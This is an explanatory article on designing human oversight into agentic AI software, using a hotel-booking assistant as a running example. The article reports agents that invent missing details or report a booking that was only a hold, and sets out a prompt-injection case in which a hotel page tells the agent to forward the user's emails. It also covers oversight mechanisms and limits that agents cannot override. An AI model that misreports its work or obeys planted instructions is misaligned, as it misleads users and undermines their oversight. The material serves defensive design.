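# Human Oversight as a Design Requirement for Agentic AI Software

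## What is agentic software, and what does it mean to oversee it?

Agentic software is software in which an AI model receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps toward it. In such a program, called an agent, the model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, and reads the result before picking the next one. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand and judge what an agent is doing, and to change, stop or undo it. Because nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, its designers have to build the means of oversight into the software.

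### The agent loop

Most current agents use a large language model, which on its own only turns text into more text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as the combination of the model, the "harness" around it, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the text the model reads, lists the available tools, executes the tool calls (the actions an agent takes outside the model), holds the passwords, and sets the stopping rule. The four parts run as a loop. The model proposes a step, the harness executes it, the environment returns a result, and the model uses that result to propose the next step.

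A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output goes to a tool that may change something in the world before anyone reads the output.

Ordinary programs also act without asking, but they differ from agents in who chooses the actions. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) sorts systems by this difference. In a simple program, the developer controls every function and when it runs. In a multi-step agent, the developer supplies some broad functions, and the model chooses which to use, when and how. In the most autonomous systems, the model writes and runs new code, so the developer no longer controls even the list of possible functions. Some researchers see this as a change in what software is.

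A hypothetical assistant has access to a person's email, calendar and payment card. The person types, "Book me a hotel for the Lisbon conference, under €200 a night." The assistant might then take the following steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. **Goal.** The request omits the dates, the name of the conference and whether the €200 includes city tax. It also leaves open whether the traveller would rather pay €210 than stay an hour away. The agent has to fill these gaps, and if the inbox mentions two Lisbon conferences it may fill them with the wrong one.
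2. **Plan.** The model breaks the goal into parts: find the dates in the email, check the calendar, search, compare, pay, add a calendar entry. A plan that skips the calendar misses the flight that lands a day early.
3. **Tool call.** The model writes a precise instruction, say a search for one room in Lisbon from 11 to 14 May. It can swap the day and the month, ask for two rooms, or choose the cheaper rate that allows no refund.
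4. **Result.** The booking site returns a page, which may be out of date or may show the price before tax. It may also contain a prompt injection, text that someone has planted to redirect the agent, such as a line in a hotel description telling it to forward the user's emails.
5. **Next step.** The model reads the result and goes on, changes course or stops. It may retry a payment that had in fact gone through, lose track of the €200 limit forty steps after reading it, or report a booking when the hotel has only put a room on hold.

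Checking these steps one at a time can miss problems because, as Hugging Face points out, operations that look safe individually can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that routinely reads an inbox and fills in web forms can paste a private address or a passport number into a stranger's website. Similarly, Zhu and Cai note that a tool call can match the expected one in every detail without anyone having authorised it or the user getting what they wanted.

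### Why the length of a run matters

Suppose the assistant gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the booking. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 100 steps that is about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three fail, and failure becomes more likely than success at 69 steps. A 90% success rate over 100 steps would require about 99.9% accuracy at each step. Consistent with this calculation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

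Real errors are not independent, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random slips at a steady rate, the agent would succeed about half the time on each task of similar length, and would succeed on all six attempts (METR's usual number) at fewer than two tasks in a hundred. It is more likely that certain tasks contain something the agent reliably gets wrong.

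If the error rate per step stays at 1% but the errors cluster, more than 37% of runs will finish without an error, and each failed run will contain more errors on average. For example, an assistant that has chosen the wrong conference will find a room for the wrong week, and every later check against its own notes will pass. Running it again, or asking a second copy of the same model, may well produce the same mistake.

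An agent can recover from some errors because it reads the result of each action. If an assistant makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% a step, and it completes about 90% of 100-step runs. Zhu and Cai report that the researchers who devised METR's measure attribute part of the recent gains to this kind of adaptation. It works only when mistakes can be repaired. An agent can redo a mistyped search in a few seconds, but it can't recover a non-refundable payment.

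METR measures agents by their "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and should be treated as rough.

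METR cautions that the horizon measures task difficulty and does not directly measure how long an agent can work alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also cautions that the tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had; only 5 of the 228 took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The November update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

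Figures from actual work are lower. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due only to better models. Even so, the tasks that agents complete about half the time are those that take a person roughly two to four hours, far short of a working week. Naam argues from data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's curve greatly overstates what agents can do in real research.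 METR's tasks and OpenAI's differ too much for a precise comparison, but the lower figures seem the better guide to messy work.

The same OpenAI data also show how much work agents do, which matters more for oversight than either horizon. Agents now complete 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day, up from 0.5. With about 46 hours of machine work per person per day, and more than two thirds of the researchers running at least four agents at once, nobody can follow the work step by step.

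### What oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They might intervene while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision or adjust its settings. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, emphasizes monitoring and intervention at run time, but also records a broader view that includes design beforehand and inspection afterwards. In the hotel booking, the user can oversee the agent at all three stages. Before the run, they can fix the dates and cap the card at €800. During it, they can watch, answer questions or press stop. Afterwards, they can read the trace (the record of what the agent did and why) and cancel the room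 if the rate allows.

A person who has such opportunities may still be unable to use them. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The hotel user has it if "stop" halts the payment or if cancelling gets the money back. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work. A cancel button that appears after a non-refundable charge has gone through is a pseudo-option.

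**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. For example, a message that reads "Book Hotel Aurora, €189?" gives the user too little information if it omits that the rate is non-refundable and the hotel is 12 kilometres from the venue.

**Self-control** means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through, which takes alertness as well as freedom of action. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A traveller answering the assistant's twentieth question between two meetings is in a similar state. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, adds to the problem.

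**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. This is easy to assume when travellers spend their own money, but if an employer pays and the traveller collects loyalty points, the person approving the booking may be happy with a €240 hotel.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A user who pressed "approve" with no way of learning that the room was non-refundable was therefore not responsible for that part of the outcome, even if the log records consent. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough, since a factory robot and a tool for ranking university applicants call for different amounts.

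Sterz and colleagues list five technical features that help human oversight, including ways to intervene and explanations of outputs, and link all five to causal power or epistemic access. They link self-control and intentions to the person and the working environment instead. For agents, that division seems too sharp, because the software also determines how often it interrupts its overseer and what it shows them when it does. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) partly supports this view. It connects a stimulating task to sustained attention and suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but it acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions.

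### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A human is *in the loop* when the system needs their approval before its output takes effect, and *on the loop* when they monitor the system as it works and can step in. Both definitions come from a legal talk that Langer and colleagues summarise. The hotel user is in the loop if the assistant must ask before paying, and on the loop if it pays without asking while they watch and can stop it. Policy writers add a third term, *in command*, for whoever decides whether to use the system, for which purposes, and when to withdraw it. The hotel user is in command when they hand over the payment card, as is an employer who forbids assistants to make purchases.

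These phrases are coarse, and researchers have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which rank an agent by the role left to its user. Feng and colleagues illustrate each level with a research request, but the hotel booking works equally well as an example.

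| User's role | How the booking goes | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user searches; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reviews on request | Everything, including the booking itself |
| 2. Collaborator | The two share a plan; the user picks the area while the agent gathers prices | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks whether distance or price matters more | Comment, pause the run, request changes |
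| 4. Approver | The agent picks a hotel and asks only for a missing password or a yes to the payment | Approve, refuse, choose beforehand which actions require a yes |
| 5. Observer | The agent books and pays; the user can read a log | Shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues keep the model and its tools the same at all five levels to support their main argument, that developers decide how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. Each level also has its own difficulty. At the fourth, they ask how to keep users from approving actions without scrutiny, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. The fifth is hard to reconcile with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a mere observer cannot oversee anything. An off-switch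 gives the user some causal power, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as paying for a hotel room.

Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on any single scale of autonomy because it hides what most determines the risk, such as what the agent has authority to change and how directly its actions affect the world. Two hotel-booking assistants could both be at level four even if one has a prepaid card and a mailbox used only for travel, while the other has the person's main bank card and fifteen years of email. Feng and colleagues partly address this by separating autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. In their example, a program that can only call a calculator may run all day without supervision and still have very little agency.

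## Why is this treated as a new way of thinking about software?

In the older view of software, a programmer writes the steps, testers check the results against a specification (a statement of what must be true for the work to count as correct), and a user operates the finished program. On a hotel booking website, for example, programmers decide what happens when someone clicks "Pay", testers try the button with valid and expired cards, and the site books a room only when a user clicks. *Fetch.ai* (2025), which describes an architecture for networks of agents, observes that the user is the only agent in this process.

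The picture was always a little idealised, since programs have bugs and spam filters that learn from examples have long sorted mail by rules that nobody wrote. Even so, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Applications* that the code and interfaces of an ordinary program largely limit what it can do in normal operation. A booking site with a bug may charge the wrong price, but it won't start reading the user's email, because it contains no code for that.

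### What delegation changes

Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, argues that agentic software differs from conventional software in when decisions are made. Programmers write the agent loop, but the loop contains no rule for what to do when, for example, a hotel is full, so the model generates a response at run time.

Alenezi (2026) adds in *From Determinism to Delegation* that the model draws each action from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. The hotel assistant might book a room near the station on Monday, then stop to ask about breakfast when it gets the same instructions on Tuesday. The model's supplier may also update it, so an agent that worked in March can behave differently in April even though nobody has changed its code.

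A designer therefore learns much less from a single successful test than they would with an ordinary program. Correctness becomes a rate, and Alenezi notes that a 94% success rate may be fine in one setting and useless in another. Even 100 test runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Delegation also changes what the user knows. Someone who books a room by hand sees the price, dates and cancellation terms before clicking "Pay", so they learn what they are buying as they book it. A user who delegates the booking supervises it instead, and sees only what the designers chose to show. Designers therefore have to build in the ability to oversee the work, which users previously had just by operating the program.

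### Oversight as a quality attribute

Software engineers distinguish what a system does from how well it does it. Speed, security and reliability are "quality attributes", which designers plan for early because they are expensive to add later. Alenezi treats oversight similarly, describing audit records, approval steps and rules for intervention as "architectural requirements rather than operational afterthoughts". *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) also treats oversight as something to design in advance, but finds it underdeveloped as a category in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do.

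A quality attribute needs a measure to be useful, so "fast" might become "95% of pages load within two seconds". Zhu and Cai propose measuring oversight by its results: whether overseers detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and how well the system recovers. An approval button does not guarantee these results, so a designer of the hotel assistant might require that nine in ten users notice a non-refundable rate before they approve it, and that "stop" prevents any charge the agent has not yet submitted.

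Measurement matters because people can misjudge how well delegation is working. Alenezi cites a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI tools, although they had forecast a saving of 20–24%. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not hold for current agents. But the mistaken forecast is a reason not to treat users' expectations as evidence that a design works.

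Luo and Leon-Garcia describe one way to build oversight into the architecture. They treat an application as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and checkpoints. Execution pauses at a checkpoint for a person's permission or advice. A written specification lists these parts and their permitted connections. It also sets a "behavioral envelope", the limits on what the agents may do and how they may rearrange the graph. Two components outside the agents enforce the envelope. An "orchestrator" coordinates tasks and controls changes to the graph, and an "agent mesh" sits between the parts, checks the interactions that a policy covers and records them.

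For the hotel assistant, the envelope might allow searches on any site, read-only access to email, and payments of up to €800 that pass through a checkpoint. Within those limits, the agent can choose how to find a suitable room. If a prompt injection causes it to try to forward the user's emails, the mesh blocks the attempt, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some of these mechanisms. It shows that software can enforce such limits, but not whether the people at the checkpoints decide well.

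This kind of work happens before the agent runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a separate mode of oversight, partly because it may not be feasible to oversee highly autonomous systems in real time.

### What the claim says is new

Writers who call this a new paradigm disagree about what is new. In a widely watched talk in June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was the programming language. He called code that people write "Software 1.0" and the learned weights of a neural network "Software 2.0". In "Software 3.0", people program a large language model with instructions in ordinary English. Karpathy was cautious about autonomy and recommended products with an "autonomy slider", which lets users choose how much to delegate, and interfaces that make the model's output quick to check.

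Cao uses "Software 3.0" differently, for agents that companies sell as a service, and makes the stronger claim that the agent is the software and any code it writes along the way is disposable. People state their intent at the start and audit the outcome at the end.

Cao starts from complexity. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, each of which may or may not interact, so there are 2 to the power *n*(*n*−1)/2 possible patterns of interaction, or about 35 trillion for ten components. Cao reasons that human ability to think through such systems is fixed while models' ability grows with computing power, and that agents will therefore solve problems too large for human programmers.

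The calculation overstates the difficulty, as Cao partly acknowledges, because real systems don't contain every possible pattern. Engineers divide them into modules so that most pairs of components never interact. If each component connects to only a few others, the number of links grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*². A bigger problem for oversight is that someone who can't work through a problem may also be unable to audit the solution. A traveller can check a hotel booking in a minute, but an accountant would find it much harder to check a payroll system that an agent has rewritten, and a more capable agent wouldn't necessarily make that easier.

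Cao reports no experiments, and some of the evidence the paper cites goes against its argument. On EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents maintain software through a series of changes, errors accumulated and scores fell to at most 38%, from over 80% on isolated tasks. Better memory and verification may well close the gap, as Cao expects, but for now the result suggests that people need to check the work before it is finished.

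### Evidence in place of output

Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that coding agents produce more than developers can audit, and that asking developers to read it all would exhaust them. They therefore propose moving from "artefact-centric" to "evidence-centric" inspection, in which developers would spend less effort reading the finished code and more judging whether they have sufficient reason to rely on it.

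In the hotel example, the artefact is the booking confirmation. The evidence might include the email the agent took the dates from, the hotel's cancellation terms, and a note that the agent found two Lisbon conferences mentioned in the inbox and assumed the one in May was the right one. A traveller who reads the note can catch a mistake that would not show in a valid confirmation.

This changes what checking involves. Traditionally, verification checks work against its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is what people need. Aleti and colleagues add process-level verification, which checks whether the agent planned and used its tools appropriately, and epistemic verification, which checks whether it represents its own uncertainty accurately. Epistemic verification needs many cases, because a single booking can't show whether an agent that reports 90% confidence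 is right about nine times in ten, as it should be.

Aleti and colleagues also separate trust, a person's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify relying on it. A fluent explanation can increase trust without making the system more trustworthy. Their own proposal is vulnerable to this problem because they describe trustworthiness as depending partly on what the system "chooses to reveal". An agent that has confidently picked the wrong conference will probably select evidence that supports its choice. It seems safer for the harness to collect at least some of the evidence, such as the original emails and the hotel's terms. Their vision paper contains no data, and they call for studies of how developers would use such evidence.

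### Who accepts the remaining risk

However good the evidence is, some risk remains, and someone has to accept it. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) build their account, "Trusted Change Governance", around the decision to accept this risk. They argue that an organisation can go from one agent to twenty much faster than it can hire and train staff or expand its capacity to judge, verify and take responsibility.

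One example is an online shop whose orders are either "active" or "cancelled". The label "cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancelled and orders that the system closed because payment timed out, so the shop wants a separate label, "expired", for the second group. Agents can quickly add the label throughout the code, but someone still has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after an order has expired, and check whether old records contain enough information to tell the two groups apart.

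Wang and Liu give each change three possible states. A change is a *candidate* once an agent or a person has produced it, and *eligible* once it has passed the engineering checks. It becomes *accepted* only when everyone whose consent is mandatory has accepted the remaining risk. For a change *x* and required people 1 to *k*:

Accepted(*x*) = Eligible(*x*) and Accept₁(*x*) and … and Acceptₖ(*x*)

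Suppose the orders manager and the payments manager must both approve the change. If only the orders manager approves, the change remains ineligible, no matter how many tests it has passed. Approval from both managers also can't make a poorly tested change eligible.

The number of agents doesn't affect who holds this authority. A founder who runs twenty agents still decides alone, whereas two engineers with independent vetoes must agree. In Wang and Liu's model, an agent can do the work but never accept the risk. They present the framework as theory that still needs testing. The framework helps oversight mainly by separating "finished", "checked" and "approved", which are easy to confuse when an agent reports that a task is done. The distinction matters more for an employee whose assistant spends the company's money than for a traveller spending their own.

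### Agents before language models

Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) had already proposed "a new programming paradigm" for agents. Programmers would define an agent by components such as its beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and agents would inform, request, promise and refuse. In an example adapted from the computer scientist John McCarthy, a passenger asks an airline's booking program for seats on two conflicting flights. The program isn't allowed to double-book, so it asks a human supervisor for permission. The supervisor refuses, and the program tells the passenger.

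This is recognisably a permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. However, the prompt appears because the program already contains a rule against double-booking. Designers of current agents can write such rules too, but they can't anticipate every action that would need one.

Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, argued that designers of complex systems can't foresee every interaction between the parts, so the parts must make some decisions at run time. The idea of letting software make such decisions is therefore not new. Jennings also predicted that agents would become a mainstream approach to software engineering, but conceded that no quantitative data showed they were better than other methods. Commercial forecasters were bolder, and Jennings quotes one who expected agents to be "pervasive in every market by the year 2000".

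Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for this established field. Researchers spent decades studying how agents should communicate, negotiate and decide whom to trust, and Botti fears that newcomers will repeat the work. Luo and Leon-Garcia reply, in effect, that earlier agents relied on symbolic plans, hand-written rules or narrow learned models, so they could adapt only to situations their designers had represented. Both points seem right. A 1990s agent could have booked the Lisbon hotel only if someone had first modelled hotels, conferences and prices for it. A language model needs no such preparation, but the limits on older agents made it easier to know what they might do.

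Researchers also debated whether people should delegate to software at all. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman argued publicly about this with Pattie Maes, who built software agents at MIT. Shneiderman was a pioneer of "direct manipulation", in which users act on visible objects and see the result at once. He wanted predictable interfaces that left users in control and responsible for what happened. Maes replied that people faced more information and more tasks than they could handle by hand, so they would have to delegate some of the work. She saw agents as a complement to direct manipulation and agreed that they needed good interfaces. An assistant that drafts an itinerary and lets the user drag the dates to change them combines the two approaches.

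In research on teams of people and robots, Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a machine teammate should be observable, so that others can see its status and intentions; predictable, so that others can rely on it when planning their own actions; and directable, so that others can change its course. Observability and directability resemble the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. Predictability is the hardest for current agents to provide, because identical requests can produce different actions. Limits can restore some predictability, so the traveller can know that the assistant will not spend more than €800 even without knowing which hotel it will choose.

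### Supervisory control and good engineering

A sceptic could go further and call the whole subject supervisory control, the long-established study of how people set goals for automated machines, monitor them and step in. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, described the supervisor's work as planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience, all of which the hotel user does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that some of their oversight work looked more like good software engineering than oversight.

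Several proponents of the new paradigm concede much of this. Wang and Liu say that responsibility, verification and human oversight all predate their framework, and that agents do not require reinventing testing or requirements engineering. Alenezi calls the relationship between old and new "symbiosis, not substitution", because agents depend on secure infrastructure, reliable interfaces and test environments that conventional engineering provides. Luo and Leon-Garcia likewise expect ordinary programs to keep doing the work that needs exact behaviour. For example, code can enforce the €800 limit every time, whereas a model may not always follow the same limit when it is written in its instructions.

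Supervision, approval, accountability and run-time choice are therefore all old, and the word "paradigm" is too strong if it implies that they are new. But designers must now provide them under different conditions. Nobody can list a general-purpose agent's possible actions as engineers can list an autopilot's modes. The overseer is often an ordinary user who states a goal in a sentence, whereas pilots and plant operators train on the system they supervise. One person can also start far more work than they can follow, as OpenAI's researchers already do with several agents each. Designers therefore can't count on the overseer's training or constant attention, so the software has to make up for more of what the overseer lacks. This is a good reason to treat oversight as a design requirement, even if it isn't a new paradigm.

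### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that designers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The four Hugging Face researchers gathered descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, then considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency.

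Mitchell and colleagues found that benefits such as assistance and efficiency can grow with autonomy, but so do risks to safety, security and privacy. One of their arguments against full autonomy concerns security. Developers can block an agent from communicating with outsiders if they control the code it can use, but an agent that writes new code may open a breach they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems. The researchers prefer "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control.

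According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy hope it will help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some also expect any artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and hope it would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over such a system, and see no clear benefit in giving it all up. Their judgement comes from a qualitative review, which can identify risks but can't measure how much each level of autonomy adds to them.

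What the proposal would rule out also depends on the definition used. In the table that accompanies their argument, the top level includes any model that creates and runs new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Under that definition, the proposal would rule out many existing products and the ability that Cao considers the main advance. The definition in their text is narrower and easier to defend. It would permit a coding agent that works inside an isolated environment, as long as the agent can't get out or loosen its own restrictions.

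Mitchell and colleagues are close to Luo and Leon-Garcia on the narrower definition, since both groups want people to set limits that agents cannot override. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems and new ways to verify that agents stay within their intended limits. If engineers can't build limits that constrain an agent that can write its own code, the argument for not building such agents becomes much stronger.

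## How can people settle what an agent should do before it starts?

People can settle much of an agent's task in advance with instruction files, written specifications, editable plans and clarifying questions. For the hotel assistant, an instruction file might contain the standing rule "never book a non-refundable room without asking". A specification would define a correct booking as one that covers the nights of the conference, costs at most €200 a night including tax, and is within two kilometres of the venue. A plan would list the agent's intended steps, so the traveller could add "check my flights first". A clarifying question might be "Your inbox mentions two Lisbon conferences. Which one do you mean?"

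Rules, specifications, plans and questions differ in who has to notice a gap. Whoever writes a rule or specification has to foresee the problem. With a plan, the traveller only has to see that a step is wrong or missing. If the agent asks a question, the traveller doesn't have to foresee anything, but the agent has to recognise that it lacks some information.

### Instruction files and specifications

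The harness adds an instruction file to the text the model reads in every run. Coding agents often use a file called AGENTS.md, which developers keep with the project's code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested whether such files help. Agents attempted well-known programming tasks using files that a language model had written, and new tasks from projects whose developers had written their own files. The files did not generally raise the success rate, and they increased running costs by more than 20% on average.

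The agents did follow the instructions in the files, but general overviews of a project didn't help them. An instruction file therefore seems best for telling an agent what it couldn't guess. The hotel assistant's file should include "I use a wheelchair" but probably not an explanation of how booking sites work. An overseer benefits when an agent obeys an unusual rule, even if the file doesn't help the agent complete more tasks.

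A specification covers one piece of work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, one developer described agreeing the product requirements, technical specification, user interface and implementation plan, in that order, before the agent wrote any code. Engineers can make specifications precise enough for a computer to check, but those written in ordinary language leave gaps. Another developer gave the example of asking for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that journey, when the developer wanted code that lets the user choose how long to stop. Developers also stated obvious details, such as which programming language to use, because they couldn't predict what an agent would miss.

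### When an agent should ask

No specification covers everything, so an agent also needs a rule for when to ask. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived one from decision theory. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. The expected value of acting is then:

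*p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user doesn't)

The program calculates the expected values of doing nothing and of asking in the same way, then picks the option with the highest value. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but slightly worse than taking the right action immediately, so it tends to have the highest value when the probability that the user wants the action is moderate. The program therefore does nothing below a lower probability threshold, acts above an upper one, and asks in between.

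The lower threshold matters most for programs that offer unrequested help. Someone who has asked for a hotel clearly wants one, so the choice is mainly between asking and acting, and a simpler rule will do. The agent should ask when:

(chance of a wrong guess) × (cost of a wrong guess) > cost of interrupting

Suppose the assistant has a 20% chance of being wrong about the date of a €400 non-refundable booking. The expected loss from booking at once is 0.2 × €400 = €80. A question takes a few seconds of the traveller's attention, worth perhaps €1, so the assistant should ask. With these figures, it should book without asking only if it is more than 99.75% sure of the date. But if the room is refundable and a mistake takes only €2 worth of time to fix, the expected loss falls to €0.40, and the assistant should book without asking even though it is no surer of the date.

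This version of the rule assumes that the traveller's answer eliminates the chance of a mistake. If the traveller is also unsure and an answer would only halve that chance, the question is worth €40 instead of €80, which is still enough to justify asking.

Interruptions also vary in how disruptive they are. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was long. LookOut could also limit the harm from a wrong guess by doing less. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the hotel assistant could reserve a refundable room while it waits for an answer.

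### Why agents misjudge the need to ask

LookOut's developers trained it to answer one narrow question, using about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. A general-purpose agent has to estimate the chance that it has misread any detail of almost any request, usually without comparable data.

Agents often fail to ask for clarification partly because of how their models are trained. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that language models learn mainly to answer questions and get much less practice deciding whether to ask one. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely sought clarification when simply given the question. They sought it even less often when also given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is worrying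 for agents because they spend much of a run collecting emails and search results.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes two earlier benchmarks with similar results. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations got longer. In the other, agents tended to invent missing details for tool calls. The hotel assistant might fill in "two adults" because the booking form requires a number.

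An agent also can't allow for information it doesn't know it has missed. If the assistant has read only one of the two conference emails, it may put the chance of a wrong date near zero and, following the ask-or-act rule, book without asking. It can also underestimate the cost of a wrong booking if it overlooks the word "non-refundable".

Clarification can also come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from instructions, by supplying the missing information at different points in the run. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time without clarification. This rose to 78% when the clarification came a tenth of the way through, compared with 80% when agents had full instructions from the start.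 Clarification 30% of the way through resulted in only 50% success, and by 70% it no longer helped.

Other information stayed useful for longer. Telling agents which data source to use still helped slightly at the halfway point, but at 90% it was worse than no clarification. On coding tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit helped even at 90%, with success at 68% against 56% without it. This last result contradicts Gulati and colleagues' claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Some of the figures rest on very few tasks.

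Gulati and colleagues then let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask for clarification. Every task lacked some information, though in some cases the gap was harmless. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through, too late to be much use if the goal was unclear. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh given that every task had something missing.

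Better training may help agents ask useful questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely, and adjusts the reward according to whether the request was ambiguous. This requires tasks with a known correct answer, and a traveller's preferences don't have one. The user must also be able to answer the questions, which *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines for programming tasks. A traveller can say which conference they mean, but probably not which of two booking interfaces the agent should call.

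### Magentic-UI

Questions about the goal are most useful early, so some designers make planning a separate stage that the agent can't skip. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that works this way. A lead model, the Orchestrator, assigns steps to the user and to other agents that browse the web, write and run code, or handle files.

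Suppose the traveller gives Magentic-UI the hotel request. If the Orchestrator judges the request unclear, it first asks a question. It then writes a plan in ordinary English, giving each step a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. The traveller can add, delete or rewrite steps, or type a comment and get a new version. Nothing runs until they accept the plan. Mozannar and colleagues call this co-planning. They chose plain English over computer programs, which are more flexible but would be harder for users to understand. As a result, a plan can't contain branches, such as "if the first hotel is full, try the second", or steps that run in parallel.

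During the run, the agent's web browser appears beside the conversation. The traveller can pause the agent, click on a different room and hand control back. The agent can also ask for help, for example with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. If the Orchestrator revises the plan, it has to get the new version approved.

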